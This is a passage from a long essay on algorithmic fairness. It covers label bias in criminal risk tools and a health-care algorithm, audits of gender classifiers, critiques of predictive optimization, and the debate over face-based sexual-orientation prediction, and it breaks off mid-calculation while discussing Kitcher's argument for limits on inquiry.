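Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, applied the division to real records. They sampled 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated the scores that four risk assessment tools would give them. Among people of the same age and sex with similar arrest histories, the tools scored Black people 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people.

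They then estimated how many offences were missing from the records. They took arrest rates for drug offences and drink-driving from a national self-report survey, and those for theft, assault, robbery and sex offences from a survey of victims. They added simulated offences to people's records and matched people again, this time on offences. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points, which suggests that the comparison based on arrests had understated the tools' bias.

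The size of the gap is uncertain because national rates may not fit one Texas county. Zilka and colleagues say it is "essentially impossible" to estimate individuals' true offending. Their method can therefore measure a risk tool's bias, but it can't provide the correct individual labels that developers would need to train a better one.

One proposed workaround is to predict only arrests for violent crime, where police are thought to have less discretion over whom to arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within the same state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places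 where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities that have been mistreated may cooperate less with the police.

A developer who assumed that arrests always exaggerate Black offending would therefore have corrected some of these figures in the wrong direction. Police files alone are also not enough to work out the right correction, because they leave out unreported crimes.

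The same difficulty affects estimates of bias in COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) puts the racial bias in a well-known COMPAS dataset at between 12.42% and 19.01%, depending on the method. It defines bias as the gap in recorded reoffending between Black and White people who are otherwise similar. But people who are alike in everything the dataset records may still differ in other ways, so unequal policing is not the only possible cause of the gap. The article describes its evidence on this point as strong but not conclusive.

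### Repairing a task by changing its target

In health care, researchers found a better target for an algorithm that had predicted spending in order to find patients who needed extra care. Unequal access to treatment had distorted spending as a measure of need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so it gave them lower scores.

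Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. They compared the 3% of patients whom each model rated as most at risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
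| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at identifying patients with high costs, which matters only if the aim is to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable".

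This repair worked because hospitals had recorded illness separately from spending. But a diagnosis usually requires a visit to a doctor, so people who struggle to get care may be sicker than their records show, and the 84% figure leaves out undiagnosed conditions. The case still shows why a model's failure with one label is a poor reason to abandon its purpose. No amount of spending data would have made the old model fair, but a critic who rejected it for that reason could still have supported a model that predicted illness.

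Criminal justice has no equally good substitute. Courts record who missed a hearing, so that label depends much less on whom the police choose to watch. But Abebe and colleagues point out that bail law concerns the narrower question of whether a defendant will flee or violently harm someone before trial. A model trained on missed hearings treats a defendant who could not get time off work like one who left the state. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) want developers to discuss such mismatches before deciding whether to build a tool.

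### Gender classification

Software that labels faces male or female raises a different problem, because people dispute the categories themselves. The best-known research on this software began with a more ordinary fault, which Joy Buolamwini described to Massachusetts legislators in *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538* (2019). Facial analysis software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

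For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The set was better balanced by sex and skin colour than existing test sets. They classified each person's skin as darker or lighter using a dermatologists' scale and ran the pictures through gender-classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

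Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The software tested is now many years old, but the results show that companies could greatly reduce this kind of bias once somebody had measured it.

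The improvements did not address Os Keyes's objection to automatic gender recognition. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes reviewed research on the technology and found that it consistently treated gender in a way that excluded transgender people, usually as one of two fixed categories that can be inferred from the body. *How Computers See Gender* (2019), by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues, later tested commercial services on Instagram photographs with hashtags about gender. The services were right about 98% of the time for women who were not transgender and about 70% of the time for transgender men. They were always wrong about non-binary people because their only possible outputs were "male" and "female".

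More photographs of transgender men might raise the 70%. Adding a third answer would not enable the software to identify non-binary people, because being non-binary has no particular look. Only the person in the picture can say which label is correct, and a developer who can ask that person has no need to guess. Critics such as Keyes therefore think that equal accuracy is the wrong goal. Software that guessed everybody's gender correctly would still be inferring it from their bodies without asking them, and if it controlled entry to a building or a changing room, its guess would override their own account of their gender.

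Defenders reply that some work needs these categories, and *Gender Shades* is an example. Buolamwini and Gebru had to sort the politicians into women and men to show that the products failed women. They used names, titles and appearance, and acknowledged that two categories were too few. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise needed to know which patients were Black, but they relied on what the patients had told the hospital. Neither study needed software to guess the categories from faces.

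The reply is better suited to cases where nobody can ask people their gender. A historian who wants to know how much screen time women received in 10,000 old films cannot interview the casts. Software could estimate how many faces viewers would take for women's, and the historian would report a total without treating any individual differently. Some people would still be miscounted, which would ruin a study of non-binary actors but might barely affect a study of women's screen time. Keyes's objection is therefore a strong reason not to let software decide an individual's gender, but a weaker reason not to use it for statistics about what audiences saw.

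### The case against predictive optimization

Many of the most consequential systems predict what people will do and treat them accordingly. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a general case against such systems. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. The definition excludes programs that apply a welfare office's existing rules. It also excludes software that chooses which districts to patrol, because that software does not make decisions about particular people.

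Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and a tool that helps decide which families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to investigate for child maltreatment. They looked for seven flaws in each. One is the mismatch between what developers can measure, such as arrests, and what they care about, such as crime. Another is that the training data may come from a different population. In some places that used one pretrial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so courts detained too many people. A third is that people's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS had 137 pieces of information about each defendant, but a simple model using two of them did about as well.

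Accurate predictions may also lead to bad decisions, since a student who is about to move to another city needs different help from one who is failing. People change their behaviour to improve their scores. Giving them a real chance to challenge a decision takes time and money, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

The remaining flaw is a mathematical limit on fairness. Suppose police will re-arrest 20% of one group and 40% of another. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the people who will be re-arrested, and 60% of its flags are correct. Out of 1,000 people in the first group, it flags 120 correctly and 80 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 10% of the 800 who will not be re-arrested. Out of 1,000 in the second group, it flags 240 correctly and 160 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 27% of the 600 who will not be re-arrested. As long as the re-arrest rates differ and the predictions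 are imperfect, no algorithm can give both groups the same share of re-arrested people flagged, the same share of correct flags and the same share of other people wrongly flagged.

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported a disparity of this kind, finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as White defendants. But the calculation uses recorded re-arrests. If the groups offend equally and police catch more people in one of them, accurate labels would remove the conflict. The theorem limits what an algorithm can do with given labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

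Wang and colleagues conclude that any use of predictive optimization is illegitimate until its developers show how it avoids these flaws. They say campaigners currently have to prove that each new system does harm. In the abstract of the journal version (Wang and colleagues, 2024), they say instead that the flaws cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms", meaning it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise.

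Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws in COMPAS, but only partial or circumstantial evidence of any of them in Velogica, a life insurance tool. They blame much of the gap in evidence on companies' secrecy, which is itself a reason to make developers explain themselves. Their evidence is not enough to condemn every possible system, and they do not claim that it is. They accept that some applications may overcome the flaws, and that low stakes make a difference, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

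A system that performs worse than advertised may still be better than what it replaces. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions cut jailing by up to 41.9% and reduced racial disparities without increasing crime. Results in real courts have been less impressive. Zilka and colleagues cite research finding that judges' adoption of a risk tool in Virginia changed neither incarceration nor crime rates. In Kentucky, according to Narayanan, a tool helped White defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed bail more than judges elsewhere. Different training data would not have changed how those judges responded.

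Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, now thinks the field has focused too much on bias. He asks readers to suppose that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be locking people up over predicted crimes they had not committed, and he says whether this is just needs a separate debate. Better data would not answer that objection, and neither would abandoning the software if judges kept detaining people based on their own predictions.

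### Research or decisions

The case against predictive optimization is mostly about decisions. Predictive optimization by definition involves making decisions about people, so a model that nobody uses this way is not an example of it. Two of the flaws, gaming and the lack of a proper appeal, arise only when a score has consequences. Wang and colleagues also note that social scientists regularly use imperfect proxies, and that errors in these proxies matter far more when someone applies the proxies to individuals than when researchers use them to study groups. Arrest data that are too distorted to justify detaining someone may still be good enough, with corrections, to estimate how unevenly police make arrests.

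Several of their criticisms depend on prediction research. For example, showing that COMPAS gained little from its other 135 pieces of information required building the two-feature model. All four are also on the provisional author list of a research agenda on prediction and intervention by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025). Narayanan cites that agenda as an overview of an emerging science that would study whom a decision helps instead of only who is at risk. He wants more research on how whole institutions make decisions, including what appeals cost and how officials respond to scores.

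The distinction is harder to maintain when a study is a step towards installing a system. The research team behind the Allegheny County tool reported its accuracy and promised to keep monitoring its fairness while the county used the scores to decide which families to investigate. The tool's developers later found that the early accuracy figures were too optimistic because information that should have been kept out of the test had leaked into it. When a team in that position publishes an accuracy figure, it is also helping to make the case for using the tool, so the demand that Wang and colleagues make of developers applies to the researchers as well.

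## Predictions that would be dangerous if accurate

Critics of criminality detectors and risk scores mostly object that the predictions are wrong or unfair. Predicting sexual orientation also raises the worry that the predictions could be right. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) reports that 66 countries treat same-sex activity as a crime, and that the penalty can be death in six UN member states. Governments could use accurate predictions to enforce these laws, so better data and algorithms would strengthen this objection, even though they would weaken one based on errors.

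### Wang and Kosinski's study

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that software could often tell gay people from straight people from their photographs. According to the broadcaster KQED, they started with 130,741 public pictures from an American dating website and kept 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, balanced between gay and straight and between men and women. Everyone in the sample was white, and the researchers labeled people as gay or straight based on what they had said about themselves.

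Wang and Kosinski ran each cropped face through VGG-Face, a neural network designed to recognise individuals, which turns a face into a long list of numbers. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict each person's label from those numbers. With one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model scored the gay man higher 81% of the time, and the equivalent figure for women was 71%. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women, where guessing would give 50%.

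The model did about as well on a separate set of Facebook profile pictures. The outline of the face alone was enough to tell which person was gay in 75% of the pairs of men and 63% of the pairs of women. Gay men in the sample tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, while lesbians tended to have larger jaws than straight women. Wang and Kosinski connected this with prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone exposure before birth influences sexual orientation. In *Author Note*, a long reply to critics that they last updated in March 2022, they say that their results do not prove the theory but that the theory makes their results more credible. The theory supports their results only if the jaws were really narrower and did not just look narrower in the photographs.

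### Grooming, pose and image quality

Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, who also wrote *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, argued for the second possibility in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that Wang and Kosinski's composite picture of straight women seemed to show eyeshadow. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore makeup more often than lesbians, that gay people were more likely to wear glasses, and that straight men were more likely to have beards and to work outdoors. Eight yes-or-no questions about such habits distinguished lesbians from straight women with 70% accuracy, nearly as well as Wang and Kosinski's model did from one photograph. Photographing a face from below also makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, so a preference for a certain camera angle can look like a difference in bone structure.

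John Leuner (2018) tested some of these explanations in *A Replication Study*, his master's thesis at the University of Pretoria. He trained three kinds of model on 20,910 dating-site photographs of people from many countries and several ethnic groups. The first copied Wang and Kosinski's neural-network method. The second used only the positions of points on the face, such as the edges of the eyes and mouth. The third used each face blurred into a grid of 25 coloured squares.

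| Judge or model | Pairs of men ranked correctly, one photograph each | Pairs of women ranked correctly, one photograph each |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges in Wang and Kosinski's study | 61% | 54% |
| Wang and Kosinski's neural network | 81% | 71% |
| Leuner's neural network | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner's model of facial points | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner's model of blurred faces | 63% | 72% |

The blurred pictures were as informative as the facial points, even though each was just 25 coloured squares with no visible jaw or nose. The model that used them must have relied on colour and brightness. Leuner suggests several possible sources for these differences, including makeup, studio lighting, and the way different phones and websites process images.

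The last possibility is serious because Leuner's data share a flaw with the criminality studies. Every photograph of a straight person came from one dating site. That site had too few gay users, so Leuner added two sites that served only gay men or only gay women, which supplied over 90% of the downloaded pictures of gay people. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising which website had compressed the file. Wang and Kosinski avoided this problem by taking both groups from one site, so Leuner's replication is weaker evidence about faces than the study it repeats.

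Leuner's other tests ruled out some simple explanations. When equal shares of the gay and straight men had facial hair, the neural network's accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%, and balancing the sample for glasses gave the same result. The angle of the head was only weakly related to sexual orientation, with no correlation above 0.16, although Leuner had already discarded pictures taken from steep angles. The three critics also each lent Leuner two photographs of themselves, in which they had changed their glasses, makeup, facial hair and camera angle to fit gay or straight stereotypes. All three models gave both pictures of each person the same label. Leuner calculated that this had a 0.2% probability of happening by chance, but the calculation assumes that the models choose labels at random, and a model that called everyone straight would always pass the test.

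Leuner concluded that the photographs carry information about sexual orientation but left open how much of it comes from anatomy and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle. Kosinski and Wang also list a later study by Dawei Wang, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), as a successful replication. In that title, Dawei Wang attributes the signal to how people present themselves.

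Kosinski and Wang reply that the source of the signal hardly matters to someone at risk, since many grooming choices are unconscious and hard to change. That is a good answer for people whose profile pictures are already online. It is less convincing when a police officer or border camera takes the photograph, because the subject does not choose the angle, the lighting or the occasion. A model's success on dating profiles does not show how well it would work on such photographs.

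### Political orientation

Kosinski next studied political orientation, for which he could get more photographs and, later, better ones. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used Facebook and dating-website pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. The model correctly identified which of two people was liberal and which was conservative 72% of the time, and 69% of the time when the two had the same age, gender and ethnicity. Human judges in earlier research scored about 55%, and a 100-item personality questionnaire scored 66%.

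The 72% applies only to people who had declared opposite views. Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users, who had called themselves centrists, given some other answer or said they did not know. Anyone using the model on a crowd would have to classify such people too.

Kosinski could not say what the model was detecting. Head angle, facial expression, glasses and facial hair together predicted politics with only 59% accuracy. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen pointed out in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (2023) that nobody had yet identified which parts of the pictures such models relied on, so it was uncertain whether the face itself was informative.

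Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation*, tried to isolate the face. They photographed 591 people recruited at an American university, who had put on black T-shirts, wiped off their makeup, shaved, pulled back their hair and relaxed their expressions. After allowing for age, gender and ethnicity, a facial recognition model's predictions correlated at 0.22 with the participants' stated views. This accounts for about 5% of the variation in those views, and corresponds to correctly telling which person is the liberal in roughly 63% of liberal–conservative pairs. When they applied the model to official portraits of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was 0.13.

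They also reported that human raters did as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. This was the highest of fifteen results, each from averaging the guesses of a different number of raters. It came from averaging 11 raters, and only 145 faces had that many. For a single rater the correlation was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and for 13 raters it was also 0.02. The algorithm's result does not depend on a choice like the number of raters, so it is better evidence that bare faces carry some political information.

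The weaker signal from the laboratory may be more worrying, because people can change a profile picture more easily than the shape of their jaw. Kosinski and colleagues conclude that facial surveillance threatens privacy more than people had thought. They accept that a correlation of 0.22 cannot show what any individual believes, but argue that even crude predictions matter when applied to millions of people.

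In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski said that critics who compared this work to physiognomy were too hasty, because facial images contain much that is not biological. Yet in their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang say that modern science supports physiognomy's main claim, that faces reveal character to some extent. The laboratory study gives this claim some support for politics, but a small average difference falls far short of letting anyone read an individual, as physiognomists believed they could.

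### Why a high accuracy can mislead

Accuracy measured on pairs does not show how often the software would be right about a person it picked out of a crowd. Suppose that 5% of a population is gay and that a classifier correctly identifies 80% of gay people and 80% of straight people. Among 1,000 people, 50 are gay, and the classifier flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 straight people. Only 40 of the 230 people it flags, about 17%, are gay. As with Wu and Zhang's criminality classifier, most flags are wrong because the trait is uncommon. Researchers who train and test on equal numbers of gay and straight people do not see this effect. Leuner reports that Gelman, Mattson and Simpson made this objection to Wang and Kosinski.

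Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but point out that the user of a classifier can choose how many people to flag. In their example, 70 of 1,000 men are gay, and a model ranks 91% of pairs correctly. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top 10. A government that tried to identify every gay man would make many mistakes, but it could be right most of the time if it targeted only a few to frighten the rest.

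Critics also objected that calling everybody straight would be right about 93% of the time, which is better than 91%. Kosinski and Wang accept that 93% is higher but reply that overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare traits. The comparison is also mistaken, because the 91% measures how often the classifier correctly picks the gay person from a pair of one gay and one straight person. Calling everybody straight would score 50% on that measure, because it gives no way to choose between the two.

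A weak prediction also becomes more dangerous when combined with other information. In the example with 1,000 people, the odds that a randomly chosen person is gay are 1 to 19. A gay person is four times as likely as a straight person to be flagged (80% against 20%), so a flag raises the odds to 4 to 19. If a second source were just as informative and its errors were independent of the first, a second flag would raise the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46%. A list of someone's online friends might be such a source, since earlier research cited by Leuner found these lists revealing.

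Where the law punishes homosexuality, the 40 gay people the software labelled correctly could face arrest, blackmail or violence. So could the 190 straight people it labelled as gay, who would have no simple way to prove the error. Legal protection does not remove the danger. Same-sex couples can marry in South Africa, but Leuner mentions the threat there of "corrective rape", in which men rape lesbians, supposedly to make them straight.

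If the classifier correctly identified 95% of each group, it would flag about 48 gay people and 48 straight people. That is only eight more gay people than before, and about 140 fewer straight people. But half of its flags would be correct instead of a sixth, so the police would have more reason to trust them. Greater accuracy would therefore make the detector more dangerous mainly by leading officials to act on results they would otherwise have doubted. If they already trusted the less accurate version, improving it would reduce the number of people harmed.

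### The case for publishing a warning

Kosinski and Wang say that their results disturbed them and that they thought for a long time about whether to publish. Their defence amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The capability already exists, since they used public photographs, standard methods and software that anybody could obtain.
2. Companies and governments are already using tools of this kind.
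3. Gay people and policymakers need to know about the risk so that they can respond to it.
4. Publication gives no advantage to people who want to abuse the method.

They conclude that it was right to publish.

The claim that the capability already existed is true only of its ingredients. Kosinski and Wang found that those ingredients could be used to predict sexual orientation, and they write that they were "terrified" by the result. If it was news to specialists, it may also have been news to a police force. But the software was easy to get, so a state that thought of the idea could have tried it without the researchers' help.

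Kosinski and Wang cite patents and press reports, including coverage of Faception, as evidence that others are already using such tools. A patent shows that somebody wanted to own an invention, but not that it works or that anyone has bought it. Two of the patents that Kosinski and colleagues cite in the laboratory study are for predicting personality from photographs, which is related to predicting sexual orientation but less dangerous. The defence could rest on the weaker premise that somebody may be using these tools in secret, since people can have good reason to prepare for a threat before anyone has confirmed it.

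Whether a warning is needed depends on what the people warned can do. Kosinski and Wang's best example is Kosinski's 2013 study, which showed that people's Facebook "Likes" reveal intimate traits. Within weeks, they say, Facebook stopped making Likes public by default. That warning was useful because a single company controlled the information and could hide it, which nobody can do for faces. Kosinski and Wang concede that hackers and foreign intelligence services will ignore privacy laws, and that few people would be willing to cover their faces. In the interview, Kosinski added that covering them would not help much, because voices, clothes, purchases and browsing histories are revealing too.

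They conclude that gay people's safety depends on tolerance and human rights more than on privacy. This may well be true, but it largely undermines their hope that individuals could take preventive measures. It also creates a problem for the plan to alert policymakers. Legislators in a democracy can respond by restricting such software, as the European Union has done. In countries that imprison gay people, the policymakers are the threat, and warning them about the software also tells them how they could use it.

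Alexander Todorov called the use of AI to read faces "morally abhorrent". He thought that merely discussing it might encourage repressive governments to try it, even if the software did not work. Leuner adds that the idea alone can frighten the people it targets. Kosinski and Wang said they gave abusers no advantage, but their assurance covers only methods, so it does not answer Todorov, who was worried about giving governments the motivation. It does not fully hold for methods either, because they posted anonymised data and their analysis code online. Other researchers need these to check the work, but they also make it easier to copy.

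Publishing a method can make it more credible as well as spread it. Kosinski and Wang compare their model's accuracy with that of mammograms and point out that a leading psychology journal published the study after peer review. Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, two American gay rights groups, called the study "junk science". A government would probably give the journal's approval more weight than the groups' criticism. Published accuracy figures also become benchmarks for other work. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which predicts which political groups will like an image, compares its own accuracy with Kosinski's 72%.

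The warning defence is strongest for the first study to demonstrate a risk that a government or company can reduce. It is weaker for later studies that only raise the accuracy, since people who have already heard the warning learn little from a more accurate model. Leuner, like Kosinski and Wang, thought people should know what their profiles reveal, but also used the thesis to investigate why the models worked. Someone who learns that the predictions depend on lighting, makeup or a website's image processing knows what to change, and has reason to doubt the software's predictions for other kinds of photograph.

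Leuner withheld the names of the dating sites, and Kosinski and colleagues withheld the participants' photographs in the laboratory study. These steps protect the people in the dataset. To protect everyone else, researchers would have to withhold whatever makes the method easier to use, but they have little to withhold when the method is built from standard parts.

### Whether judging people by their faces wrongs them

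The case against these predictions has so far rested on persecution and violence, but a philosophical argument known as the Liberal Argument Against Facial Discrimination applies even without a persecuting state. It concerns software sold to police that supposedly identifies future murderers, thieves or terrorists by the structure of their faces. The argument is that if a government uses such software, its officials will treat people worse because their faces happen to match a pattern. Widespread discrimination based solely on facial structure could be as unjustified and harmful as similar discrimination based solely on race. Equality before the law, a central value of classical liberalism, forbids unjust discrimination by the state, so government use of the software carries a significant risk of violating that value.

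The argument relies mainly on the comparison with race, which helps to explain why accuracy would not make the practice acceptable. People do not choose their bone structure any more than their ancestry. Suppose that men with wide jaws really did commit slightly more crimes. Almost all wide-jawed men would still be innocent, and police who stopped them for their jaws would be treating them as suspects because of what other people had done. Most people who oppose racial profiling would not change their minds if somebody showed them a correlation.

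The comparison also has limits. Racial discrimination has a history of slavery, segregation and exclusion, and people with wide jaws have suffered nothing like it. To account for this, the argument is set in an imagined future where discrimination by face has become widespread. Treating people differently because of their faces is not always wrong. A doctor who suspects a genetic condition from the shape of a child's face does so to help the child. The wrong must therefore lie in the burdens officials impose and their reasons for imposing them.

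The argument only partly fits sexual orientation. A government that jails gay people wrongs them whether it finds them through software, informers or their own letters, so the main injustice is the persecution. The argument better explains the wrong done to straight people whom the software flags, since they would suffer for resembling gay people. It also assumes that the software reads facial structure. If the software responds to makeup and lighting, people could in principle avoid being flagged by changing how they look, although a state that made them do so would be restricting their freedom in another way.

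As it stands, the argument does not apply to research. Wang and Kosinski sorted photographs and published averages, and no official stopped or refused anyone because of the scores. The argument's conclusion is about government use, and it is accompanied by proposals for protecting liberal values if governments adopt the software. The argument could be extended to research by adding a premise, either that being classified is wrong in itself or that the research makes discrimination more likely.

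The idea that classification is itself wrong depends largely on consent. People on a dating site had declared their orientation to possible partners, which is not the same as agreeing to help train a detector. The Facebook users in Kosinski's 2021 study had agreed to the use of their data in research, and the participants in the laboratory study had given informed consent. An objection about consent would therefore apply to only some of these studies. Recruiting willing volunteers would remove the objection, but the resulting detector would be just as dangerous to everyone else.

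The link between research and later discrimination is a better basis for restraint, but its strength varies with the study. Collecting millions of photographs to build a more accurate detector of sexual orientation brings a usable tool closer, while showing that an existing detector fails on ordinary photographs may do the opposite. Researchers can decline the first project and still pursue the second. Some have been more cautious still, and the team that predicted hundreds of life outcomes in 2026 left out sexual orientation. Companies can also limit their products, although a government could train its own model without those limits. The two commercial image models that Datta and colleagues tested consistently refused to guess a person's sexual orientation from a single photograph.

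## Freedom of inquiry and Kitcher's argument for limits

Research can also do harm before anyone builds a system from it. When scientists treat it as an open question whether women are naturally unsuited to demanding jobs, or whether a racial minority is born less intelligent, people may think less of those groups whatever the research finds. In *Risky Inquiry*, Basu argues that philosophical inquiry carries moral risks too, even though philosophers rarely experiment on anyone. She rejects the common view that ethical oversight would be out of place in philosophy.

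The philosopher Philip Kitcher turned this worry into a precise argument about research into natural differences between sexes and races, first in a 1997 article and then in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). If his argument works, scientists can have a duty not to pursue a question even if it makes sense, their methods harm nobody and they don't plan to build anything.

### Mill's case for open discussion

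In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson published *Sociobiology*, which applied evolutionary theory to the social behaviour of animals, including humans. Critics accused him of claiming, on weak evidence, that human nature makes present sex roles and social inequality inevitable, and called these conclusions politically dangerous. Wilson replied that they had misread him and that bringing politics into scientific debate threatened the spirit of free inquiry. Kitcher traces this defence to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

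Mill gave four reasons for letting people express unpopular opinions. Nobody is infallible, so the accepted opinion may be false, and people who silence its rivals may never find out. A mostly false opinion may still contain some truth the accepted view lacks. People who never hear their beliefs challenged come to hold even true ones as prejudices, without knowing the grounds for them. Eventually they may forget what the beliefs mean. These reasons seem to support research into unwelcome hypotheses, since open study should expose the false ones and let people learn from any that are true.

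Kitcher accepts that debate often has these benefits, but he asks why Mill valued them. Early in the book, Mill says that the only freedom worthy of the name is that of "pursuing our own good in our own way", as long as we do not stop others from pursuing theirs. On Kitcher's reading, Mill defends open debate because people need it to decide how to live, and he mainly has in mind opinions that give a life its direction, such as religious ones. This defense does not directly establish a right to do any research one likes. Research that leads others to treat a group as inferior may even leave its members less able to pursue their own good, so a follower of Mill could have a reason to limit it.

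Other philosophers read Mill differently. Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, notes that Alan Ryan thinks Mill was not mainly concerned with scientific ideas, while Helen Longino thinks he meant to include them. Kathleen Okruhlik doubts that Mill would have condemned investigating any claim to truth, and suggests that he would have called for more research from the opposing side. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, answers that Mill withdrew protection even from opinions when someone expresses them in circumstances that incite harm. Kitcher's argument does not depend on Mill's support, because its premises are about how research affects people.

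### Kitcher's five conditions

Kitcher imagines a society in which one group, "the underprivileged", live substantially worse than other people. Part of the reason is that people once widely believed the group to be naturally inferior. Most now reject that belief in public, but traces of it remain. Let C be a characteristic of the group, R a role in society and S a field of research that could produce evidence on whether people with C are naturally less suited to R. For example, C might be some biological trait that women have and men lack, and R might be a senior job. Kitcher's argument applies when five conditions hold:

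(a) If people think the evidence favours the hypothesis, their attitudes towards the group will partly revert to what they were. If they think it counts against the hypothesis, the remaining prejudice will not shrink significantly.

(b) If belief in the hypothesis becomes widespread again, the lives of the group's members will get worse, partly because governments will withdraw help and partly because people will openly call the group inferior. The research will not noticeably improve the group's position unless the remaining prejudice shrinks significantly.

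(c) People will typically think the hypothesis more probable than the most reliable methods of assessing the evidence would make it.

(d) The evidence will very probably be indecisive, so that reliable methods would give the hypothesis a probability of about 0.5.

(e) The bias is so strong that most people will treat such indecisive evidence as making the hypothesis nearly certain.

Conditions (a) and (b) describe what Kitcher calls a political asymmetry, in which the research can hurt the group but cannot noticeably help it. Condition (c) describes an epistemic asymmetry, a public tendency to give the inegalitarian hypothesis more credence than it deserves, and (e) specifies how strong that tendency is.

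The research will probably leave the question open (d), but most people will think that it has confirmed the hypothesis (e). Their old attitudes will then revive (a), and the group will suffer (b). Even if the evidence clearly favours equality and people accept it, (a) and (b) imply that the group gains nothing noticeable. The expected value of the research for the group is therefore negative. Kitcher adds the moral premise that people should not do things they can expect to make the worst-off even worse off, and concludes that scientists should not pursue S.

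His 1997 article had a stricter rule, which Hicks quotes, to pursue research if and only if its expected utility for the underprivileged is positive. Taken literally, this would rule out a study of black holes that made no difference to them. The 2001 version avoids the problem because it applies only to research that can be expected to leave them worse off.

Kitcher argues that research into inegalitarian hypotheses will mostly produce unjustified confidence, so a person who cares about truth has less to lose by giving up that research. He does not assume that such hypotheses are false. He also does not rely on the more radical idea, which he sets aside for later in the book, that some truths would damage people's sense of their own worth so badly that nobody should discover them.

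Kitcher thinks the history of science supports the epistemic asymmetry. From the skull-measurers of the nineteenth century to modern studies of inherited intelligence, he sees a recurring pattern in which many people accept a claim of natural inequality, critics slowly show that the evidence does not support it, and a new version appears after a period of doubt. For the political asymmetry, he argues that policymakers who believed in natural inequality would cut programmes meant to reduce it. He adds that books defending natural inequality typically outsell the replies. He admits that this case is only preliminary and that confirming (a) and (b) would take a lot of detailed sociological work.

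### How the expected value depends on the benefit

A simple calculation shows how much each asymmetry contributes. Let q be the chance that research leads the public to accept the inegalitarian hypothesis. Suppose that acceptance would do 10 units of harm to the group, and that the group would gain b units if the public did not accept it. The expected value of the research for the group is

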